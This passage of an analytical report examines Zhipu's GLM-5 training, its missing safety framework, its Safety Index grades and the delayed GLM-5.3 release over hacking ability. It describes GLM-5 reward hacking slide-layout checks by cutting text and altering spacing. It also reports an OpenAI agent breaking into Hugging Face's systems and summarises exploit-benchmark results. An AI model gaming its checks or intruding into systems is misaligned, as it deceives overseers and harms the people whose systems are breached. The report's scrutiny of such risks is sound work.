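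These rewards address one of the main weaknesses of human comparisons, that an annotator may approve a wrong answer because it looks good. But they also remove an opportunity to penalise harm. An annotator can mark an answer down for being dangerous, whereas a program that checks whether code works will give full marks to a working attack. The GLM-5 report doesn't say that Zhipu trained the model to write attacks, but rewards of this kind only improve competence, so any restraint has to come from another part of the training.

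The general stage would be the natural place for it. According to *GLM-5*, this stage had three objectives:

- **Foundational correctness** covers following instructions, logic, factual accuracy and fluent language. Zhipu treats it as a precondition for the rest, because a polished answer with false information can mislead people.
- **Emotional intelligence** means answers that are empathetic, insightful and close to natural human conversation.
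- **Task-specific quality** means doing a particular job well, such as translation, role-play or creative writing.

The three objectives do not include safety, which the GLM-4.5 report had listed with instruction following and factual accuracy among the things annotators considered. Emphasizing empathy might make the model kinder to a distressed user, but it could also encourage flattery. None of the three objectives covers when the model should refuse.

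Zhipu combined three sources of reward for this stage because each has weaknesses. Rules are precise and easy to understand, but they only work for things a program can check, such as the length of an answer. An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, much as ChatGLM's reward model did. Its scores are consistent and quick to produce, but the chatbot can learn to exploit its weaknesses. A generative reward model is a language model that evaluates an answer, sometimes with a structured assessment. Zhipu found this type harder to exploit but less consistent.

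Experts still wrote answers for Zhipu to use as examples of style and quality, because AI-written answers tended to become wordy and formulaic. Human preferences may also have shaped the outcome reward models, but Zhipu doesn't explain what data it trained them on. Human comparisons had been the basis of the whole ChatGLM-RLHF method, but by GLM-5 they were at most one part of the last reinforcement-learning stage.

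A final step restored skills that the model had lost along the way. Copies of the model from earlier stages acted as teachers, and the training program compared the probability that the teacher and the current model gave to each token:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / current model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 80% and the current model gives it 40%, the advantage is about 0.7 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 10%, the advantage is about −1.4 and training makes it less likely. This method addresses the forgetting that Zhipu had seen in ChatGLM more generally, because developers no longer have to write an example of each skill they want to protect. It could also preserve refusals, if an earlier stage taught them and the prompts for this step included some dangerous requests. Zhipu says its fine-tuning data covers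 chat, reasoning, coding and agent work, and lists no separate category for safety.

GLM-5 very likely had some safety training, although Zhipu stopped describing such training publicly in 2026. Its successor, GLM-5.2, refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, and a model doesn't usually learn to do that from training on mathematics problems and software repairs.

### Reward hacking as a quality problem

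Zhipu is more open about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The GLM-5 report gives an example from training the model to make presentation slides.

The model wrote each slide as a web page, and Zhipu scored each slide in three ways. A program checked details such as colours, fonts and spacing in the code. It then displayed the page and measured the actual size and position of every element. Finally, it checked the finished image for faults such as large empty areas.

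Zhipu trained GLM-5 to fit content neatly on slides by measuring the displayed page. The model sometimes satisfied the measurements by cutting off text that was too long or manipulating the spacing, so Zhipu changed the display program to close these loopholes. After the full training process, the share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%, and people preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons.

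The fix worked because the developers could see what had gone wrong. A missing line of text is obvious, but a subtle fault in a long program might pass every test. Zhipu partly anticipated this problem when building its command-line tasks, and used another AI agent to make them harder to solve through exploits or shortcuts. It doesn't report how often GLM-5 tried to cheat on coding tasks, or whether the cheating carried over to tasks outside training.

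Researchers who worry about loss of control are interested in the same behaviour, because a capable agent that pursues its score at the expense of its instructions could do much more harm than produce a badly laid-out slide. Zhipu treats the behaviour as an engineering and product quality problem, which is reasonable for a fault in slide layout. But for a model designed to work alone on long tasks, a published rate of such behaviour would have been useful evidence about a severe risk, and Zhipu was already collecting the training records needed to calculate it.

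### What Zhipu tested in GLM-5

For the GLM-5 report, Zhipu tested the model on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, software repair, web research and tool use. It also built its own tests of website design and long programming projects, and compared GLM-5 with GLM-4.7 on translation, multilingual conversation, instruction following, general knowledge and tool use. The appendices give settings for the main tests, instructions for simulated customers and details of the website tasks. None of this tests for harmful content, involves red-teaming or assesses severe risk.

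One benchmark, CyberGym, comes close to a safety evaluation. It measures how well AI agents deal with real security flaws in software, and Zhipu lists it among its coding results. GLM-5 solved 43.2% of 1,507 tasks, up from 23.5% for GLM-4.7. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 50.6%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 41.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.9%. In *GLM-5*, Zhipu calls the result a significant improvement and notes that only Claude did better.

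A company that followed the Seoul commitments could have used this score in a risk assessment, because the ability to find and reproduce security flaws helps attackers as well as people who repair software. The score nearly doubled from one model to the next, which might have prompted questions about who could now carry out an attack and how much sooner, but Zhipu doesn't discuss either.

Without a threshold, GLM-5's benchmark score of 43.2% is just a good result. To set one, Zhipu would have had to decide in advance what score would be worrying and what it would do in response. If it had announced, for example, that any model scoring above 40% would go to outside security experts before release, readers would have known that GLM-5 had exceeded the threshold and could have asked for the experts' findings.

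Zhipu's settings would also need to change. It gave GLM-5 one attempt at each task, with a 250-minute limit and no web access. These conditions are sensible for comparing models, but a real attacker can try many times and look things up, so the score may understate what an attacker could do with the model.

Zhipu let outsiders test GLM-5 for purposes other than safety. Andon Labs independently ran a simulation in which the model managed a vending machine business for a year, and GLM-5 finished with $4,432. Zhipu also released the model anonymously as "Pony Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, because it wanted opinions that didn't depend on its reputation or nationality. A quarter of users guessed that the model was from Anthropic. The anonymous release gave people access to a powerful model without telling them who was responsible for it, and the report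 describes no risk assessment beforehand.

The missing safety section could have innocent explanations. SafetyBench had become less informative, since five of the seven models in the GLM-4.5 comparison scored within two points of each other. Technical reports are mainly for engineers, and a developer can publish safety results separately. Chinese regulators also require their own content tests, and a company can submit the results without publishing them.

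These explanations better explain why Zhipu dropped SafetyBench than why it didn't replace it. Zhipu's researchers were familiar with a fuller kind of report. For one of their customer-service tests, they used corrections from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. By August 2026, Zhipu was treating cyber scores as a reason for caution. It published GLM-5.3's results on CyberGym and another hacking benchmark, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

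## Whether Zhipu published the safety framework it promised

Zhipu missed the deadline of 10 February 2025 and still had no public safety framework more than a year later. In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked developers about the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

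Zhipu's survey answer matters because without it, outsiders could say only that they had found no framework. In December 2025 METR listed Zhipu among six signatories that had not yet published one, but METR could have missed a document, especially one in Chinese or with an unexpected title. Zhipu would know whether it had a framework, and it had good reason to mention one in a survey that would affect its grade.

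The Institute sent out the survey on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the answer doesn't cover the second half of the year. The Beijing News and Simon Willison mentioned no framework when they covered the GLM-5.4 release in November, which is weak evidence that there was still none. Any framework published after the survey closed would have been more than fifteen months late.

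Zhipu hadn't published risk thresholds separately either. It told the Institute which team works on safety, but the Institute found no clear governance structure. In its answers, Zhipu didn't name anyone who can stop a release.

### Zhipu's grades in the AI Safety Index

The Index grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute's staff gather public documents, test results and survey answers, and a panel of seven outside experts uses them to grade each developer from A to F. Each expert grades only some of the areas and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the area grades.

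Zhipu ranked fifth in both of the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, out of eight companies in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and out of nine in the July 2026 edition.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
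| Information sharing | C− | D |
| **Overall** | **D (1.12)** | **D− (0.88)** |

The fall in the overall score is hard to interpret because the panel gained a member between the two editions and the Institute added two indicators. The grades for individual areas are more informative. Zhipu got a C− and Meta a D− in "Current harms", the area closer to content safety, which mainly covers results on public safety tests, along with privacy, past incidents and military use. Zhipu did worse than Meta in "Risk assessment", with an F against a D+. That area is closer to frontier risk and covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release.

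Gaps in Zhipu's reporting on GLM-5 explain the F. The Institute's staff found no published results on biological or chemical weapons, automated AI research, deception or manipulation. They found the model's score on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, but noted that Zhipu hadn't presented it as part of a risk assessment. They also found no sign that Zhipu had tried to draw out the model's full abilities, or run a trial to see whether access to the model helped people do harm.

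The grade for safety frameworks depends on four indicators: whether a company identifies its risks, sets measurable limits, plans how to stay within them and assigns responsibility. Zhipu had no framework, so the experts had almost nothing to judge. Zhipu avoided an F because it had signed general safety commitments and had a dedicated safety team. One expert dismissed the commitments as "generic".

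Alibaba Cloud, which didn't sign the Seoul commitments, also got a D−, while the French signatory Mistral got an F. A reader couldn't tell from these grades alone which of the three companies had promised to publish a framework.

The evidence sheet for this area may have contributed to that. It listed the Seoul commitments for Mistral but only a set of Chinese industry commitments for Zhipu, although Zhipu had signed both. Another sheet correctly listed Zhipu as a Seoul signatory with no framework, but an expert who graded only safety frameworks might have overlooked that Zhipu had missed a deadline.

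### What Zhipu told the Institute

Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey. Zhipu did, and its answers describe more safety work than its recent technical reports do.

Zhipu said it had a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff. They work on "immediate product safety", which includes classifiers that detect harmful requests and ways to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The question also covered longer-term research, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but Zhipu didn't list any.

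Zhipu selected all five emergency measures on the form. It said that it could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours and quickly restrict what a model does. It also said that it had held a live drill in the past year, and that it had a written plan with a named incident commander and a way to reach government agencies at any hour. These would be good measures for a chatbot on Zhipu's own servers, but they do little once a model's weights are public.

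In one answer, Zhipu said that it had run fine-tuning tests on its current flagship model in one area, "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy", which concerns models that hide their aims or act independently. In these tests, a developer trains a copy of its model to be good at a dangerous task, then measures how capable it becomes. The GLM-5 report describes no such test. If the answer is accurate, Zhipu had run at least one dangerous-capability test by mid-2026 without publishing the method or the result.

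Such tests are especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can give it the same training. OpenAI told the Institute that it had run them on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for biology and hacking, and had published a paper on the results. It hadn't run them on GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private. Zhipu selected neither biology nor hacking, although criminals could misuse an open model for both.

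Zhipu also said it had a written policy of telling a regulator if testing showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The survey defined this as a level of risk that bars release under the company's own safety framework. Zhipu may therefore have an internal framework with at least one threshold. But it could also have meant Chinese content rules, which already require providers to report illegal material to the authorities.

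The Institute could not check these answers, and companies have an incentive to make themselves look good. Zhipu's admission that it had no public framework gives some reason to trust its other answers, but a multiple-choice answer is a poor substitute for a document that other researchers can criticise.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, was the only leader among the nine companies to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Zhang's signature makes it harder to explain the missing framework by a lack of interest in severe risks, at least on Zhang's part. It is also in tension with chief scientist Tang Jie's memo nine months later, which put AGI ahead of short-term profit.

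### How the other signatories did

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR checked each framework for nine elements, including capability thresholds and conditions for stopping a release. The table combines those results with METR's notes on the other eight companies.

| Signatories | What they had published by December 2025 |
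|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment |
| Magic | Framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, but not deployment |
| Naver | Framework with conditions for halting deployment, but no capability thresholds |
| Nvidia | Framework with conditions for halting development, but no capability thresholds |
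| Cohere | Framework with neither thresholds nor conditions for halting |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance, which METR doesn't count as a framework for severe risks |
| Samsung | A safety framework for AI that runs on devices, which METR lists separately |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, **Zhipu** | No framework |

By METR's count, only nine of the 20 signatories had published capability thresholds. The pledge allows other kinds of threshold, so the three frameworks without capability thresholds don't necessarily break it. Still, Zhipu was one of many signatories that had failed to deliver something important they had promised.

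This may have changed since December 2025, when METR made its findings. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute confirmed that Mistral still had no public framework, but Zhipu is the only other company in the bottom three rows that its Index covers. METR's findings are therefore the best available guide to 01.AI and MiniMax, the two other Chinese signatories.

A company can also publish a framework without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

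Some of the strongest frameworks have since become weaker. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced some binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry. Critics could identify these changes by comparing the frameworks with earlier versions. Nobody can make the same comparison for Zhipu, which might have become more or less cautious since 2024.

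### Why some companies published and others didn't

An early start explains part of the difference. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI already had one when it signed in Seoul, so both only had to maintain a document they had written for their own reasons. But METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered just three policies, so most of the twelve probably started later than that or finished around the time of the summit, and a company starting from nothing in May 2024 could evidently write one.

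Company size is a poor explanation for who has published a framework. IBM and Samsung are huge but have no framework on METR's list, while Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has one. Zhipu had fewer resources than Google or Microsoft in early 2025, but a first framework needn't be long or expensive to write.

Cohere and Naver published frameworks although neither was at the frontier in 2024, so publishing one didn't depend on building the world's most capable models. Joining late didn't always prevent it either. Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time as MiniMax and 01.AI, three days before the deadline, and METR lists frameworks from both Nvidia and Magic.

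Legal duties have probably become a more important reason for developers to publish frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to define measurable levels of risk. The Index links recent updates from several American companies to these rules. But the European duties started in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, so they can't be the main reason anyone published on time. Mistral signed the European code and still had no public framework in 2026. Zhipu has taken no public position on the code.

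Nationality shows the clearest pattern. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere, and none of the three from China. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight without a framework is about 5%:

(8/20) × (7/19) × (6/18) ≈ 0.05

This is suggestive at best, because there are so few companies and the pattern is easy to notice after the fact. The problem also occurs outside China, at Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute.

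American developers often explain themselves to the public through voluntary policies, whereas Chinese developers mostly answer to regulators. The Institute plausibly suggests that this difference may partly explain why Chinese companies have made few voluntary commitments. A framework written for foreign readers would do little to help Zhipu with the officials who approve its services, and it could create trouble if the company later fell short of its own thresholds.

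The Institute found no binding national rule or formal standard in China that explicitly deals with frontier risk or sets out how to assess it, so Chinese regulation doesn't fill the gap. If Zhipu assesses such risks only when a regulator requires it, the company may have little to report.

### Possible defences

Zhipu hasn't publicly argued that it complied with the pledge or that the pledge didn't apply. It could offer several defences, some better than others.

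Nobody could enforce the pledge, and it set no standard format for the framework. The lack of a penalty helps explain why Zhipu let the deadline pass, but the company had still made a promise and accepted the praise that came with it. The lack of a set format, if anything, made the task easier. Published frameworks vary widely, and METR offers free drafts that a company could adapt, so Zhipu could have published a short, imperfect document and improved it later.

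The best defence is that Zhipu wasn't at the frontier in early 2025. Under the text in AGORA, signatories promise to develop "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly and to publish a framework that demonstrates how they have done so. A company with no frontier models could argue that it had nothing to demonstrate.

But Zhipu's own rating of GLM-4 weakens the claim that the pledge never covered its models. Thresholds are also most useful before a company reaches them, because they commit it to a response while the decision is still hypothetical. One of METR's drafts is for "pre-frontier" developers, so a company slightly behind the frontier had a suitable template.

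The argument also became weaker with time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier. Zhipu didn't use this defence in the survey, though it could have used the box for further comments to say that it considered its models outside the pledge. Its answer ended with "(yet)", which suggests that it still thought it might publish a framework.

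The survey gives some support to the idea that Zhipu has internal rules it prefers to keep private. Besides the emergency plan and the policy on telling regulators, Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. It said it hadn't published this plan because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained.

That is a sensible reason to expect a plan to change, but the pledge allows signatories to revise a published framework. Anthropic has revised its framework repeatedly, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023. The pledge's exception for sensitive details also doesn't justify withholding every threshold. The law firm Freshfields believed the signatories had agreed to release details of their thresholds before the French summit.

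**Zhipu joined a Chinese equivalent instead.** In December 2024, two months before the Seoul deadline, Zhipu was among the first companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted strong similarities with the Seoul pledge, including promises to test for severe threats and be open about what models can do. Signatories also agreed to set realistic baselines for safety risks and appoint a leader responsible for AI security.

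These commitments may well have mattered more to Zhipu than the Seoul ones, since its domestic peers and officials would notice whether it took part. But they are another list of promises shared by many companies, and they don't specify what risks Zhipu considers intolerable, how it would measure them or when it would refuse to release a model. Zhipu would have to answer those questions in a document of its own, which it had agreed in Seoul to publish.

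## The delayed release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to assess the model's safety and strengthen its safeguards. The company wrote in the model card that cyber capability had grown faster than it expected during post-training. Six months earlier, Zhipu's GLM-5 report had presented a hacking score as a measure of coding skill, but the company now treated scores of the same kind as a reason to delay releasing the weights.

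### The launch and the wait for the weights

Zhipu delayed only the release of GLM-5.3's weights. DoNews reported that subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use the model from the first day and that several outside coding platforms offered early access. Zhipu said it would harden the model before releasing the weights, to limit its potential use in attacks as far as possible while keeping it useful for defence.

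Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu would offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. It planned to start with selected launch partners and admit others later. Anthropic had set up a similar scheme, Project Glasswing, for its Mythos models. Zhipu also said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It intended these safeguards to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing.

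Zhipu published the weights on 28 August, 14 days after the launch. Li Zixuan, who heads Z.ai at Zhipu, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, according to IT之家.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, as SemiAnalysis notes. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu wrote its own licence. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, an article on a German technology site, the new licence grants nearly the same freedoms, but a company that sells access to AI models and whose group earns more than $10 billion in twelve months must pass a security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

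This condition probably does little to stop attackers. It covers the biggest cloud companies, which tend to have their own security teams, but exempts small hosts that let anonymous customers run the model without any checks. It may also have a commercial purpose, because large cloud companies could otherwise sell the same model for less than Zhipu does.

### What the three hacking tests measured

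Zhipu ran GLM-5.3 on three hacking tests and published the scores at launch. Its model card also lists scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen attribute the same scores to Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
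| ExploitBench | Get from a crash towards control of a browser engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Build working attacks within six hours (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

CyberGym uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. For each one, the model has to write an input that triggers the flaw and makes the program fail in a way that monitoring software can detect. It doesn't have to find a new flaw or turn one into an attack.

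The result depends heavily on how much the model knows about the flaw at the start. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company Noze, cites an older OpenAI model whose success rate rose from 3.45% to 17.12% as testers gave it more information. Zhipu doesn't specify in the model card how much information GLM-5.3 received.

With 1,507 tasks, the margin of error on each score is nearly two percentage points, so GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points over Anthropic's model could easily be due to chance. Its gain of 7.3 points over GLM-5.2, or about 110 more tasks, is too large to be due to chance.

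ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It divides an attack into 16 steps, and the score reflects how many of them the model completes. GLM-5.3 could therefore have scored 54.4% without taking over the browser engine in more than half of the cases. If every step counts equally, a model that completed eight steps on every flaw would score 50% without finishing any attack.

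The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any program they like. Zhipu gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a score of 32.2% on ExploitBench. But in tests by American and British government institutes, Kimi K3 didn't reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. Zhipu didn't publish the number of flaws on which GLM-5.3 reached this stage, although that would have been more useful for judging the danger than the average score.

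ExploitGym, the test closest to what an attacker needs, measures whether a model can turn flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel into working attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 15% of the tasks in six hours, compared with 4.5% for GLM-5.2. In two hours it completed 105 tasks, far more than GLM-5.2 did in six. The leading American models still did about twice as well as GLM-5.3 over six hours.

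### How much of the increase was unexpected

GLM-5.3's cyber capability was only partly "emergent", the word Zhipu used to describe it. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu made all the improvements by training it for longer on more varied tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu wanted a model that was better at finding flaws and was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them.

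The company had some warning from its earlier models' rising scores on CyberGym. GLM-4.7 scored 23.5%, GLM-5 43.2%, GLM-5.1 68.7% and GLM-5.2 77.2%. These scores aren't strictly comparable with GLM-5.3's, partly because Zhipu gave GLM-5 250 minutes for each task and GLM-5.3 unlimited time. Even so, the increase from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 was the smallest in the series, and Zhipu doesn't appear to have publicly treated any of the earlier increases as a reason to delay a release.

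A developer that rewards a model for finding flaws has good reason to expect it to get somewhat better at attacks too, because both depend on understanding how a program fails. The Seoul commitments ask signatories to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and doing so seems clearly appropriate here. Zhipu could have decided before the training run what level of exploit skill would worry it.

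### The ledger of 2,436 flaws

On launch day Zhipu also opened a public register of security flaws that its GLM models had helped find. By 18 August the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, and 1,097 of the findings were rated high or critical. Axios reports that some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects.

The register is evidence that GLM models can do useful security work outside a benchmark, but it doesn't show what GLM-5.3 can do alone. Other organisations submitted most of the findings. According to noze, the security company Clouditera contributed 1,364 of them, or 56%, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities contributed 325 and 212. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names several more partners, including the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Zhipu doesn't seem to have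 published how much of the searching and checking the experts at these organisations did themselves.

That matters because checking can be most of the work. CyberGym describes a search for new flaws in which AI agents produced 759 crashes, only 35 of which still occurred in the latest version of the software. Checking by hand left nine distinct, previously unknown flaws.

Outsiders could examine only 53 of the findings, about one in fifty. Zhipu and its partners kept the details of the other 2,383 private under embargo. This is normal practice, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights just ten days later. If maintainers had not yet fixed many of the embargoed flaws, an attacker might have been able to find some of them with the new model.

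### What two weeks of hardening could achieve

Most of Zhipu's safeguards, including the request filters, monitoring and identity checks for trusted access, work only on a supervised server. Zhipu acknowledged on X that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

Hardening could have made a more lasting difference if it had weakened the model's ability to build attacks. Zhipu may have meant this when it said it aimed to limit attack potential, though removing the skill without damaging defensive work would be difficult. The hacking scores in the model card are identical to those Zhipu announced on 14 August, and the company published no separate scores for the hardened version, so either hardening didn't change those abilities or the scores describe the model before hardening. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved.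 *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, judged that the released model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse.

The model's size is another barrier. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 1,500 gigabytes in its full form, or 217 gigabytes in the most compressed version, which loses a good deal of quality. KIberblick argues that anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model, so the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest.

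This is a reasonable point about cost, but a host's controls don't apply to a private copy, as KIberblick acknowledges. Hardware may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. Noze describes software that runs GLM-5.2, which is the same size as GLM-5.3, with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk. It is slow, but that may not matter to an attacker who can leave a computer running for days.

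### How close Zhipu came to the Seoul commitments

Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay to open weights on safety grounds. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models. His claim covers only publicly justified delays, and other labs may have delayed releases for safety without announcing it. The announcement still matters because public explanation is a large part of what the Seoul signatories promised.

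The release came closer to meeting the Seoul commitments than anything in Zhipu's earlier technical reports. The company identified a severe risk, measured the relevant ability and compared the results with those of other leading models. It then changed its release plan, brought in outside security experts and told the public why. Zhipu had also compared GLM-5's hacking score with those of other leading models, but hadn't discussed what the score meant for attackers.

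Zhipu still had no threshold for delaying a release. It never said which score had triggered the delay of GLM-5.3, so nobody can predict whether its next model will be delayed. Zhipu could have based a threshold on ExploitGym. For example, it could have announced in June that any model completing more than 100 tasks in six hours would need an outside assessment before release. GLM-5.2 completed 39 and would not have needed one, while GLM-5.3 completed 130 and would have.

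Zhipu also published no safety evaluation. The model card contains capability scores and instructions for running the model, but no refusal rates, red-teaming results, findings from the security partners or tests of the model with its refusals removed. The launch post, *GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities*, promoted the model's scores and the register of flaws. None of the detailed press coverage of the launch mentions safety results either.

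Zhipu never said publicly what assessment result would have made it postpone the release of the weights again or cancel it. It announced the release date at the same time as the assessment, and then met that date. An assessment with a fixed end date may still uncover problems that the developer can fix in time. But under the Seoul commitments, a company must be prepared not to deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risk below its threshold.

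Zhipu doesn't appear to have mentioned the Seoul commitments in connection with GLM-5.3. They are absent from the model card and from the launch coverage by Reuters, Axios, DoNews, eWeek and KrASIA. The company publicly attributed the delay to the model's abilities. This weakens the case that the commitments caused the delay, although people inside Zhipu may have had them in mind.

### Marketing, regulation and the case for openness

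The delay can also be read as marketing, since saying that a model is too good at hacking for immediate release also advertises it. KrASIA describes cybersecurity as a new selling point for Zhipu, and the company compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The wording of Zhipu's access scheme also resembled Anthropic's. The delay meant that for two weeks customers could use the model only through Zhipu's hosted service. Zhipu needed the revenue, and eWeek quotes Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, calling its commercial position "completely unsustainable".

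There is no direct evidence that Zhipu delayed the weights for publicity. Safety and publicity could easily both have played a part, but the practical steps the company took suggest that publicity was not its only motive. It worked with security firms, reported flaws privately and started a programme called Open Source Shield to check selected open-source projects for flaws. KIberblick considers the delay notable because Zhipu normally competes by releasing models quickly. If the company hoped to impress investors, it did not succeed at first, as its shares fell 3.6% on the day of the launch.

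Governments may have been another audience. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models, and Axios wrote in August that the Trump administration seemed to be looking at ways to regulate such models. A developer that shows it can manage the risk itself has a better argument against restrictions from either government.

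A month before the launch, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, argued in an internal memo that frontier AI should remain widely accessible. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) describes the memo, which Bloomberg first reported. Tang wrote that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. At the launch, Zhipu made a similar case for defenders, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools too, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't decide who gets them.

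A recent incident supports Tang's view. In July the AI company Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to respond to an OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. According to Axios, it turned to the Chinese model after safeguards stopped American models from helping. Defenders often need to analyse working attack code, and a model's safeguards may fail to distinguish them from attackers. Defenders who have their own copy of an open model don't have to convince a provider that their work is legitimate.

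The argument is weaker on oversight. Researchers can study open weights, but nobody can see what a user does with a private copy. Wide participation also helps only if defenders repair their software faster than attackers find ways in. Many organisations are slow to install updates, so a flaw can remain useful to criminals long after a fix is released. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned three days after the launch that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models and has an interest in this view, as Zhipu does in Tang's.

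The delay is somewhat at odds with Tang's memo, because holding back the weights is a barrier. One way to reconcile them is to see the short delay as a head start for defenders before the open release gives everyone access. This policy is sensible if the head start is long enough for important repairs. Zhipu hasn't explained why it chose two weeks, and it set the date before finishing the assessment.

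### What Zhipu did with later models

Zhipu released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, one day before those of GLM-5.3. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that people had already been using the model under the name Ox Alpha, without being told who made it. Zhipu revealed that it was the maker when it published the weights, under the ordinary MIT licence. With 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3, the smaller model may well have been less dangerous. But it is much easier to run, and without a published threshold, readers can't tell why GLM-5.3 needed a two-week wait and GLM-5.3-Flash didn't.

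In November, Zhipu repeated the practice with GLM-5.4 and extended it to the API, which also had to wait for safety work.

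## What outside testers found in GLM models

Zhipu published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 but no results on how well its safeguards worked. Once the weights were public, outsiders could test both its hacking ability and its safeguards. In 2026, GLM models were tested by government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, the non-profit SaferAI, the AI security company Irregular, and Anthropic, a Zhipu competitor.

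Tests like these show how a released model behaves under conditions the tester chose, but not what Zhipu tested before release. The company may have privately measured a risk that only outsiders have written about.

### What GLM-5.2 could do

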